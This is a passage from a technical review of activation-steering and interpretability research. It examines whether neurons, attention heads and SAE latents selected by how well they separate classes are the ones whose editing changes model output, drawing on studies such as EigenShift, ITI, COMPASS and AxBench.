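Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redefining Experts* that AurA confuses detection experts, which respond to toxicity in the text so far, with generation experts, which make the next word toxic. They say that methods like AurA suppress both, which harms the model's fluency and its ability to recognise toxic text.

AurA's labels describe text that the model reads, so a high AUC shows only that a neuron responds to toxic input. But detecting toxic text and producing it are hard to separate in a language model. The model predicts the next token at every position, including the one just before an insult, and each token it generates becomes part of its input. A neuron that responds to a hostile tone could also make another insult likely.

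Shaik and colleagues also question whether the neurons AurA calls experts are good detectors of toxicity. In four models, between 11 and 23 per cent of neurons had an AUC above 0.5, and only 4 to 9 per cent had one above 0.55. AurA barely damps neurons with an AUC close to 0.5, which makes this a smaller problem for the method. Still, it is surprising that so few neurons exceeded 0.5, since about half of uninformative neurons should. One possible reason is that the toxic comments were shorter than the others, which would lower the AUCs under maximum pooling.

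### EigenShift

To target generation experts, Shaik and colleagues developed EigenShift, which edits the model's final matrix. This matrix turns the last vector, h, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites the calculation as a sum:

token scores = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction in activation space, perpendicular to the others. The dot product vᵢ·h measures how strongly h points in that direction, σᵢ is a fixed strength, and uᵢ lists how much the direction raises or lowers each token's score.

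They let the model write text and used a classifier to identify toxic tokens. For each direction, they then calculated

Δᵢ = (average of vᵢ·h before toxic tokens) − (average of vᵢ·h before non-toxic tokens)

They selected the directions with the highest values and multiplied their strengths by a factor below 1. This has the same effect on the token scores as damping those directions in h just before the final matrix.

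The next table gives their comparison with AurA. The toxicity figures are percentages, on a different scale from those that Suau and colleagues used.

| Model | Toxicity, no edit | Toxicity, AurA | Toxicity, EigenShift | Perplexity, no edit | Perplexity, AurA | Perplexity, EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.13 | 3.59 | 4.71 | 6.23 | 19.30 | 9.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89 | 6.75 | 4.65 | 6.26 | 8.26 | 9.89 |
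| GPT2-XL | 8.80 | 8.10 | 8.01 | 22.14 | 20.64 | 21.97 |
| MPT-7B | 11.13 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 6.80 | 7.66 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74 | 2.91 | 3.24 | 8.99 | 10.29 | 9.33 |

In Shaik and colleagues' main result, EigenShift reduced Llama 2's toxicity by 58 per cent and raised its perplexity by about 3.6. AurA reduced toxicity more but tripled perplexity. However, Suau and colleagues had found that AurA raised Llama 2's perplexity only to 7.96, so the two versions of AurA may have differed in some important way. This makes EigenShift's advantage uncertain.

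Shaik and colleagues describe AurA and EigenShift as comparable on MPT-7B. Their combined score for toxicity and perplexity is 93.9 for AurA and 87.7 for EigenShift. But AurA's score is based on a stated toxicity reduction of 99.75 per cent, and the fall from 11.13 to 2.83 is a reduction of about 75 per cent. Using the corrected figure lowers AurA's score to about 81, below EigenShift's. On Falcon-7B the two methods score almost the same, with 77.8 for AurA and 78.9 for EigenShift.

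EigenShift's comparison with AurA measures toxic output and perplexity. It doesn't test whether AurA makes a model worse at recognising toxicity, so the results don't establish that detection and generation experts are separate sets of neurons.

EigenShift also selects discriminatively, because Δᵢ is a difference of class means. Unlike in AurA, the labels describe the token that the model is about to write, and the directions feed straight into the token scores, so EigenShift avoids signals that later layers don't use. But Δᵢ leaves out uᵢ, which determines the tokens that a direction promotes. A direction could be more active before toxic words and still mainly raise the scores of harmless ones.

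The Llama 2 result also came from a large edit, which set 1,024 of the 4,096 directions to zero. Shaik and colleagues tried smaller edits too. Multiplying the strengths of five directions by 0.9 appeared to lower toxicity from 11.13 to 9.28 per cent, and removing 410 directions gave almost the same figure, 9.21. Such a slight change to five directions should do very little, so the unedited model's true rate may have been closer to 9.3 per cent. In that case, removing 1,024 directions cut toxicity by about half, and removing 410 or fewer had almost no effect.

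## Are the attention heads that decode a property best the right ones to edit?

A researcher who steers a model through its attention heads has to choose which heads to edit and which direction to add in each. Labelled examples can guide both choices, though perhaps not equally well. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the practice of editing the heads with the most accurate probes. *REAL* (2025) calls this approach "widely adopted".

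### Steering towards truthful answers

Li and colleagues tested their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired the questions with true and false answers, ran the pairs through the language model LLaMA-7B, and recorded each head's output at the last token. They trained a linear probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3 per cent of validation pairs correctly.

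They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024. As the model writes each token, ITI changes the output a of each selected head to

a′ = a + ασθ

where θ is a direction of length 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. With a strength α of 15, the edit moves each selected head by 15 standard deviations.

Li and colleagues compared several choices of θ, using the best strength for each. The score in the table is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by always replying "I have no comment".

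| Direction added in the selected heads | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 |
| Random direction | 31.2 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 |
| Difference between mean activations on true and false answers | 42.3 |

Using the difference of means, ITI raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. For LLaMA-7B itself, putting example answers in the prompt worked better than ITI, scoring 49.5 per cent compared with 43.5 when each method could use 5 per cent of the questions.

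The table shows that the choice of direction matters, and that the direction a probe uses to separate the classes is not the best one to add. The evidence for the choice of heads is weaker. Steering every head gave a score of 35.4 per cent, so editing fewer heads helped. But Li and colleagues did not try 48 random heads, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from ranking the heads with probes.

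### When hundreds of heads tie for first place

A ranking by probe accuracy is useless if the probes' task is too easy. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ITI to make Qwen3-8B obey a formatting instruction that was missing from its prompt. They trained probes to distinguish questions with the instruction from the same questions without it, then selected 48 of the model's 1,152 heads.

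For each of five instructions, between 643 and 745 heads classified all 40 validation prompts correctly, so the selection depended on how the code broke ties. For the instruction to end every answer with "Hope this helps!", 650 heads classified every prompt correctly, but steering the selected heads had a success rate of zero.

The labels in this experiment describe the prompt, so a probe only needs to detect the extra words. A larger validation set might break the ties, but it would still rank heads by how well a probe can detect the instruction from them, which may have little to do with whether they help the model follow it.

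Probe-based selection has also given mixed results on less trivial tasks. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an ITI-style experiment in which the best head in a Llama model had a probe accuracy of 78.5 per cent, but steering the selected heads brought no gain. The same procedure worked in other models.

### Scoring a head by its push on the output

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) kept ITI's difference-of-means direction but chose the heads differently. They prompted language models to answer short maths problems directly. Each model answered each training problem once, and the researchers recorded every head's output at the last prompt token, just before the answer began.

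For each head, they calculated the mean output on problems the model went on to answer correctly, μ₊, and on problems it got wrong, μ₋. The head's correctness direction is the difference, scaled to length 1:

θ = (μ₊ − μ₋) ÷ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The next step is to work out what steering the head adds to the residual stream. A matrix called the output projection, W_O, converts the head's output into a residual-stream vector. Steering with a strength of 1 therefore adds

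δ = W_O σθ

Dutta and colleagues then needed a target on the output side. They counted how often each token came first in correct answers and in incorrect ones, and subtracted the second frequency from the first. If "To" opened 60 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of incorrect ones, for example, its entry in this list of differences, Δp, would be 0.4. The transpose of W_U, the final matrix that produces the token scores, turns this list into a residual-stream direction:

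u = W_Uᵀ Δp

Adding u to the final vector tends to favour the tokens that open correct answers over those that open incorrect ones. The COMPASS score of a head is the inner product of the target direction and what steering the head adds:

s = u · δ

A head can separate correct from incorrect problems perfectly and still have a score near zero. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and u = (1, 0). If one head has δ = (0.1, 3) and another has δ = (2, 0.5), their scores are 0.1 and 2. Steering the first head changes the residual stream more, but almost all the change is perpendicular to u. A score can also be near zero because W_O shrinks the head's direction, or negative because the head pushes towards the wrong tokens.

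The score resembles an intervention attribution with u in place of the gradient, but unlike the gradient, u does not include what later layers do to the edit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that such direct scores miss a head that affects the output only through later MLPs, so a score near zero does not prove that a head is irrelevant.

Dutta and colleagues found that the score was not reliable for comparing heads at different depths. They therefore limited the search to a band of late layers, chosen using 300 development problems, and steered the eight highest-scoring heads in that band. In one comparison, the best band for Llama-3.1-8B was the last layer alone.

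A score that ignores later layers can still select effective heads. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that, in experiments on conflicting instructions, heads chosen by such a direct score worked about as well as heads chosen with the full gradient, and much better than random ones.

### What happened to accuracy

Dutta and colleagues compared COMPASS with their own version of ITI, which used the same kind of direction in the eight heads with the most accurate probes. They tested three models on GSM8K and SVAMP, which contain school-level word problems, and on MATH-500, which is harder.

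| Model | Problems | No edit (%) | ITI (%) | COMPASS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
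| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

COMPASS raised all nine scores, and ITI lowered eight of them. Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly lower MATH-500 baselines, 40.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 53.8 for Qwen3-4B, but the difference hardly affects the comparison. Dutta and colleagues report an average gain of 16 points on GSM8K, but the average calculated from the table is 23, largely because Gemma4-12B gained 38.6.

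Dutta and colleagues tuned COMPASS more than ITI. They tried strengths from 8 to 32 for ITI and reported the best result. For COMPASS, they started from the same range but also tuned the band of layers, while ITI's heads could come from anywhere in the network. An edit in an early layer passes through many more layers than one near the end, so it can disrupt much more of the computation. A strength of zero leaves the model unchanged, so a strength far enough below 8 would have brought ITI's scores back close to the baseline. The large drops in ITI's scores are therefore partly a result of strong steering, and they don't show how much worse ITI's heads would be at a suitable strength.

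A separate experiment controlled for depth and strength. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.8 per cent without an edit and 45.0 with COMPASS. It scored 41.1 with eight random heads from the same band, steered along their own correctness directions at the same strength. So the choice of heads mattered even within the band, although the 3.9-point gap is only about 20 of the 500 problems. No test used the heads in that band with the most accurate probes, so ITI's poor results could come from the depth of its heads as much as from the use of probes to find them.

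Much of the benefit came from very few heads. On GSM8K, steering one head raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65.0 to 75.1 per cent, and steering eight raised it to 83.7.

### The same edit at differently chosen heads

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, ran a fairer test of location. To get Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write code with fewer security flaws, they trained probes to tell safe code from vulnerable code and selected the 256 heads with the most accurate probes. They then zeroed each head in turn and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed.

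For all five types of flaw, a head's probe rank had almost no correlation with its effect (between −0.07 and 0.02). The most important head for each type ranked between 64th and 249th. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a head's effect can be towards either safe or vulnerable code. If heads with better probes had larger effects in both directions, the correlation could still be near zero. The test also left out three-quarters of the model's heads.

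Yan and Yao then added a difference-of-means direction to either the heads with the best probes or the heads with the largest measured effects towards safe code. They tried the same strengths and numbers of heads for both methods. The table shows each method's setting with the best joint score, which is the share of correct programs multiplied by the share without a detected flaw.

| Type of flaw | Vulnerable, no edit (%) | Vulnerable, best probes (%) | Vulnerable, largest effects (%) | Joint score, no edit | Joint score, best probes | Joint score, largest effects |
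|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 48.9 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 40.7 | 42.4 | 64.6 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 38.8 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 54.0 | 44.1 |

For every type of flaw, editing the heads with the largest effects led to less vulnerable code than editing the heads with the best probes. On average, the vulnerable share fell from 41.9 to 21.1 per cent with the first group and to 33.1 per cent with the second. But editing the heads with the largest effects often made the programs work less well, and the heads with the best probes had the higher joint score for three of the five types. The average joint score was 42.2 for both groups. With only 51 to 70 test questions per type, the smaller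 differences may be noise.

In this experiment, choosing heads by their effect on one output gave more control over that output but did not make the model more useful overall. The selection still relied on separability, because both groups came from the 256 heads with the best probes.

Heads chosen by their measured effect on one task can also matter on another. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) shortlisted heads in a small language model by their direct effect on the answer, then narrowed the list by intervening on those heads. They selected the heads using strings of repeated symbols and tested them on questions about written reports. Ablating eight selected heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

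### Where to edit and what to add

COMPASS uses an estimated effect only to choose which heads to edit. The direction it adds still comes from separating two classes, and that direction was essential. When Dutta and colleagues added random directions of the same size to the selected heads, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 39.7 per cent, below the baseline. Reversing the correctness direction cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.9 to 46.8 per cent. Although these results count against choosing heads by separability, they support using it to find the direction to add.

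On TruthfulQA, changing the edit helped more than changing the heads. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) replaced ITI's heads and its edit separately. The score for truthful and informative answers was 36.7 per cent with ITI's heads and a new kind of edit, and 26.9 per cent with newly chosen heads and ITI's edit.

A separating direction that works may not work for the reason its name suggests. The prompts in the COMPASS experiments asked for a direct answer, but correct answers often opened with "To", as in "To solve this, treat the 2 boys as a single unit". The steered models also opened this way and wrote out a short calculation. Llama-3.1-8B's average output on GSM8K grew from 93 to 143 tokens. The models may be right more often when they are about to show their working, in which case the "correctness" direction partly separates working from guessing. Dutta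 and colleagues could have tested this by beginning each answer with "To" without steering, but they did not report such a test.

*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a small transformer on puzzles in which it combines six numbers to reach a target, writing down each step and going back when a route fails. By the end of the model's working, probes could predict with an AUC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct. Steering the model towards correctness through the heads that best separated correct from incorrect attempts did not reliably help, and neither did steering random heads. In one of the best results, 5 of 256 answers changed from wrong to right and 4 changed from right to wrong.

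Nwadike and colleagues also trained a direction to make correct answers more likely, without using separability. It corrected 5 answers but made 3 correct answers wrong. So choosing directions by separability can't fully explain the failure. Perhaps no fixed direction makes this model better at the puzzles.

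## Do SAE latents chosen by their activations change the output?

AUC scores an SAE latent by its activations, which the SAE's encoder computes, while steering with the latent adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activations. The encoder and decoder are related because the SAE is trained to reconstruct the model activations that make its latents fire. But the model activations that show which word has just appeared need not be the ones that make the model write that word next.

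### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed one score for how closely a latent follows the input and another for how strongly it shapes the output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the latent promotes most according to the logit lens. This method passes the latent's decoder direction through the model's final normalisation and the matrix that produces token scores, skipping the layers in between.

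For the input score, Arad and colleagues collected 20 to 100 sentences in which the latent fired strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the latent's list:

input score = (top-activating tokens on the list) ÷ (all top-activating tokens)

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the latent by ten times the activation of the most active latent. They then found the token on the list that ranked highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, the calculation is

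P = (1 − r ÷ |V|) × p

output score = P with the edit − P without the edit

The rank has little effect on the output score, because a token with a probability of 0.01 must be among the 100 most likely, and the models in this study have about 256,000 tokens in their vocabulary. The score is therefore roughly the probability that the model gives the latent's best token after the edit. Without the edit, that probability is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so one run of the model per latent is enough.

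Arad and colleagues studied two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. One latent, in layer 8, fires on the word "primary" and has variants of "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When they steered with it moderately, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher, and when they steered strongly, the model repeated "school". A latent in layer 22 has variants of "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they steered with this latent at a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and at a higher strength it repeated "hair".

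The "primary" latent clearly affected the output at high strength, but it made the model continue as if it had just read "primary", and a likely next word is "school". A researcher who wanted the model to write "primary" would call this a failure, though someone studying how the model completes "primary school" might call it a success.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in each layer. In the first half of the network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Very few latents scored high on both. When they steered with those few, the model often wrote words that go with the latent's top token, such as "lenses" for a "contact" latent.

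These results are only indirect evidence about AUC, because the input score doesn't measure how well a latent separates two sets of texts. The "hair" latent has an input score of 0 because the tokens it fires on most strongly are not on its list. It could still have a high AUC for texts about hair if, for example, it fires on the words just before "hair".

A low output score doesn't show that a latent is causally irrelevant, either. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents tied to a single word and ablated those whose decoder direction closely matched one token's input embedding. This significantly lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE tested. Ablations in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while those in late layers changed the output more directly.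 An early latent can therefore matter to the output even if amplifying it on a neutral prompt doesn't promote the tokens on its list.

Many of the effects were small, however. The token's score changed by more than 0.1 for 58 per cent of the latents for numbers, but for only 13 per cent of those for ordinary nouns. The effects also depended on which SAE Cho and colleagues used. With SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96 to 98 per cent of cases. Latents from other collections were harder to replace, even on the same language model. The effect of ablating a latent for a word in one SAE is therefore weak evidence about the effect of ablating a similar latent in another.

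Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score identifies good latents for steering by generating 50 short texts with each latent and counting the tokens from its list. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Keeping the same number of random latents instead did not change the average. Filtering by score also helped within the later layers alone, where it raised the average from about 0.8 to the same 1.1 to 1.4. However, the test closely resembles the score, since both measure whether a latent promotes the tokens on its own list.

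### How SAEs rank on AxBench

*AxBench* is a more independent test, with one half for detecting concepts and one for steering. In the detection half, each method must distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Directions found from labelled examples, including the difference of class means, did best, and SAEs were not competitive.

In the steering half, a model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards a concept. A language model judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

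score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. Any single rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't do well by just repeating the concept's name.

The table gives steering scores for two layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 500 concepts per layer. Results marked "rerun" come from Arad and colleagues, and the others come from *AxBench*.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
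|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model to include the concept) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (trained changes to weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of class means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent chosen by AUC | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
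| SAE rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Choosing the latent that best detected a concept, as measured by AUC, gave almost the same scores for steering towards that concept as choosing the latent whose automatic description matched it.

Arad and colleagues say that filtering by output score improves SAE steering by a factor of two to three, but that figure compares their filtered results with the original *AxBench* scores. Their own unfiltered run already scored higher than the original, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Compared with that run, filtering raised the score by a factor of about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

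The filter also makes the test easier. Each concept is paired with a latent, so removing a latent removes its concept from the average. The filtered score covers only the concepts with effective latents, while the scores for LoRA and the other methods cover every concept. Someone who needs to steer towards a removed concept would have to find another latent or use a different method.

### Do interpretable latents steer better?

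In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test a version of the idea that latents with clear meanings are also good for steering. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 latents active at a time.

To measure interpretability, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent from examples of its activations. The model then used the description to predict which new texts would activate the latent, and the score was the share of correct predictions. They measured steering with the *AxBench* method, using 100 latents from each SAE. They then compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's τ. If no SAEs have tied scores, this is

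τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Across the 90 SAEs, τ between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The link was stronger for the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54, and disappeared or possibly reversed for the least sparse. It was positive for four of the five designs and negative for the fifth, though that negative value could easily be due to chance.

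This comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE are better for steering, which is what a researcher choosing latents needs to know. Interpretability is also different from separability, since a latent's meaning can be easy to describe but unrelated to the behaviour under study.

Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents are simply ineffective for steering, whatever their meaning. They therefore proposed to select latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence about the next token. They take the k most likely tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_k, and calculate

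C = −(log p₁ + … + log p_k) ÷ k

Wang and colleagues compute C with and without the amplified latent and favour latents that change it by a large amount in either direction. For example, if k is 2 and the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, C is 1.26. If the edit changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, C rises by 0.29 to 1.55. The model has become more certain in this example, although Wang and colleagues interpret a rise in C as a loss of confidence. Their mistake doesn't affect which latents they select, because the selection ignores the sign of the change.

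The rule needs no labels or description of a concept. It finds latents that have some effect on the next token but does not identify the effect. Wang and colleagues report that it raised steering scores by an average of 52.5 per cent compared with selection by output score. Part of the gain may come from the last step of their procedure, in which they tested steering with several groups of highly ranked latents and kept the best group for each SAE. After this selection, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared (τ of about zero).

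### Predicting the effects of ablation and steering

Guo and colleagues proved that observed activations and outputs generally do not determine the effect of an edit. They also measured how much this matters in practice, using SAEs for four language models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B) and eleven tasks, including recalling capital cities, giving antonyms and adding numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

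In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. The latents were ranked by FDFI, a statistical measure of importance that allows for correlations between latents. Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit to the top-ranked latent was four times larger. The example was chosen partly because it favoured gradients over FDFI, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

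They also compared two ways of predicting what an edit would do. The first was the intervention attribution, which comes from the gradient. The second was a probe that predicts the answer's log-probability from the activation along the latent's direction at the last token of the prompt. In ablations of single latents that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in only 17 to 35 per cent.

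The probe's figures are worse than guessing, mainly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe predicts no change whenever a latent never fires at the last token, the only position it reads. FDFI selected 756 combinations of latent and task, and in 548 of them the attribution was large enough to count. The probe predicted the same direction as the attribution in 217 of those 548 and the opposite direction in 114. In another 213 the latent never fired at the last token, and in the remaining 4 the prediction was negligible for other reasons. When the probe's prediction was not negligible, it therefore agreed with the attribution about two-thirds of the time.

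Averaging over all prompt positions almost removes this blind spot, but it doesn't make the probe reliable. The effects predicted by probes that used averages differed from the attribution in direction in roughly half of cases for the Gemma models, a third to two-fifths for GPT-2 and a sixth for Llama-3.1-8B. The predicted effects were also still much too large.

Steering gave similar results. Guo and colleagues steered by a small amount with each of the latents that had the largest probe slopes. The slopes typically overestimated the effect by a factor of 130 to 400, and predicted the wrong direction for 21 to 50 per cent of latents. The gradient predicted the correct direction for all 380 combinations of latent and task, but this was almost guaranteed because gradients describe the effects of small edits.

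A stronger test is to steer by an amount equal to the latent's highest activation. The gradient still predicted the direction of the effect correctly in at least 93 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 83 per cent for the probe. At five times that amount, the gradient's estimate of the size of the effect was badly off for most of the latents FDFI had selected.

### Which rule finds latents with large effects?

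Guo and colleagues also selected groups of up to ten latents by six rules and ablated each group on prompts not used to select it. FDFI was a partial exception, because they had chosen its latents earlier on a separate set of prompts. The table gives the average size of the effect, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability. Most values are calculated from the averages and differences Guo and colleagues report.

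| Selection rule | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference of class means | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Mann–Whitney rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | <0.01 |

The rank test essentially selects the latents with an AUC furthest from 0.5, using the top third of prompts by the answer's log-probability as targets and the bottom third as non-targets. Groups of latents chosen by attribution had larger effects than groups chosen by the rank test, correlation or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than groups chosen by difference of class means in 24 of the 28.

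Attribution has an advantage in this comparison because it selects the group with the largest predicted effect on the answer's log-probability, and the comparison measures the size of that effect. A large effect is also not necessarily useful, because an ablation that makes the correct answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

The size of the edits explains part of the gap. Unlike correlation and the rank test, the difference of class means tends to select latents with large activations, which may be why it did better. But attribution still beat the rank test, correlation and the probe coefficient on every model after Guo and colleagues divided each effect by the size of the edit.

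FDFI did well for a method that uses no gradients or interventions. Its groups had larger effects than the attribution groups on Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference between the two rules could be due to chance. Observational evidence can therefore help find groups of latents that affect the output, but it was much less useful for ranking latents within a group. FDFI's top-ranked latent had the largest response to moderate steering in only 3 or 4 of 28 combinations of model and task, about as often as a randomly chosen latent would.

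The comparison shows that latents selected by AUC have smaller effects than latents selected by gradient. It includes no randomly selected latents, so it doesn't show whether latents selected by AUC have larger effects than random ones.

### When selection by activations works

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results on *AxBench* by selecting latents with labelled data. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, and treated the latent as detecting a tag when this share exceeded a threshold. They then scored every latent-tag pair.

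Their score was a version of F1 that penalises false alarms heavily:

score = 2 × TPR ÷ (2 × TPR + 999 × FPR + FNR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and FNR is the share of target posts that the latent misses. In the earlier example, the precise latent fires on 30 per cent of targets, and the noisy one fires on 80 per cent of targets and 40 per cent of non-targets. This score is 0.46 for the precise latent and 0.004 for the noisy one, whereas AUC ranks the noisy one higher. Poor results from selecting latents by AUC therefore may not hold for every separability score.

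For each forum, Jørgensen and Hansen also removed latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On several forums, steering with the selected latents scored close to the LoRA result from *AxBench*, but below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from the labelled data and the rest of the procedure.

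The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs because the LoRA score comes from different concepts. The tags were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the *AxBench* concepts. Keeping only the best pairs also selects concepts for which the SAE happens to have a good latent. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each latent, while *AxBench* used one strength for all.

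Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with random latents is more informative. They steered with random latents and with latents selected without the output score, each towards its existing automatic description, and the selected latents did better. This may be partly because the selected latents had clearer or simpler descriptions, but the result is evidence that a separability score can find latents that steer better than average.

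However, the score also depended on steering results, because Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted its settings, including the penalty for false alarms, to improve steering on seven forums in one layer. The same settings also worked on four other forums and in another layer, none of which were used for tuning. A researcher can therefore use a small number of interventions to choose a separability score, then apply it to many more latents.

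CorrSteer (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, ICML 2026) selects latents for steering by correlation. Correlation did poorly in the ablation comparison, but that comparison measured the size of the effect on one given answer. CorrSteer steers a model as it generates text, where a latent with a modest effect in the right direction is more useful than one with a large effect in the wrong direction. Guo and colleagues' results are a reason to test latents selected by correlation on the intended task, but they don't show that CorrSteer fails.

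In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that latents selected by activation passed a test against matched random latents. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics while it answered questions. In 7.4 per cent of these responses, the model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. It never did this in 7,892 responses without steering.

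To look for latents involved in this behaviour, McKenzie and colleagues paired 38 questions with the model's normal answers, then shuffled the answers so that none matched its question. They selected 26 latents whose activations differed between the matched and shuffled pairs. Setting these latents to zero reduced the share of responses with a new attempt from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and the share in which a new attempt improved the answer from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. The quality of first attempts barely changed, so the ablation had not simply made the model worse at answering questions.

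McKenzie and colleagues also ablated random latents that matched the selected ones in how often and how strongly they fired. The share of successful corrections rose from 3.8 to 4.2 per cent, which could be due to chance. Ablating the selected latents also reduced successful corrections by 30 to 45 per cent on 20 new questions, which came from five other subject areas and were not used for selection.

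The selected latents therefore contribute to self-correction as a group, but most of the behaviour remained after they were ablated. Some appear to track the structure of the text more than whether it is on topic. About half were more active on mismatched answers and the rest on matched ones, and both kinds contributed to the reduction in self-correction. So the direction in which a latent separated the examples didn't predict whether ablating it would make self-correction more or less common.

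## What do separating features track when they do not drive the behaviour?

Worked solutions to maths problems use phrases such as "let's break this down" more often than ordinary web pages. An SAE latent that fires on those phrases will separate the two kinds of text, and a researcher who looks only at the AUC ranking could mistake it for a latent that carries out reasoning.

Recent studies have found that such latents track four kinds of signal. A contrast set, a set of examples in which two properties that normally occur together appear separately, can often reveal these signals.

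| What the latent tracks | Why it separates the classes | Contrast set that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
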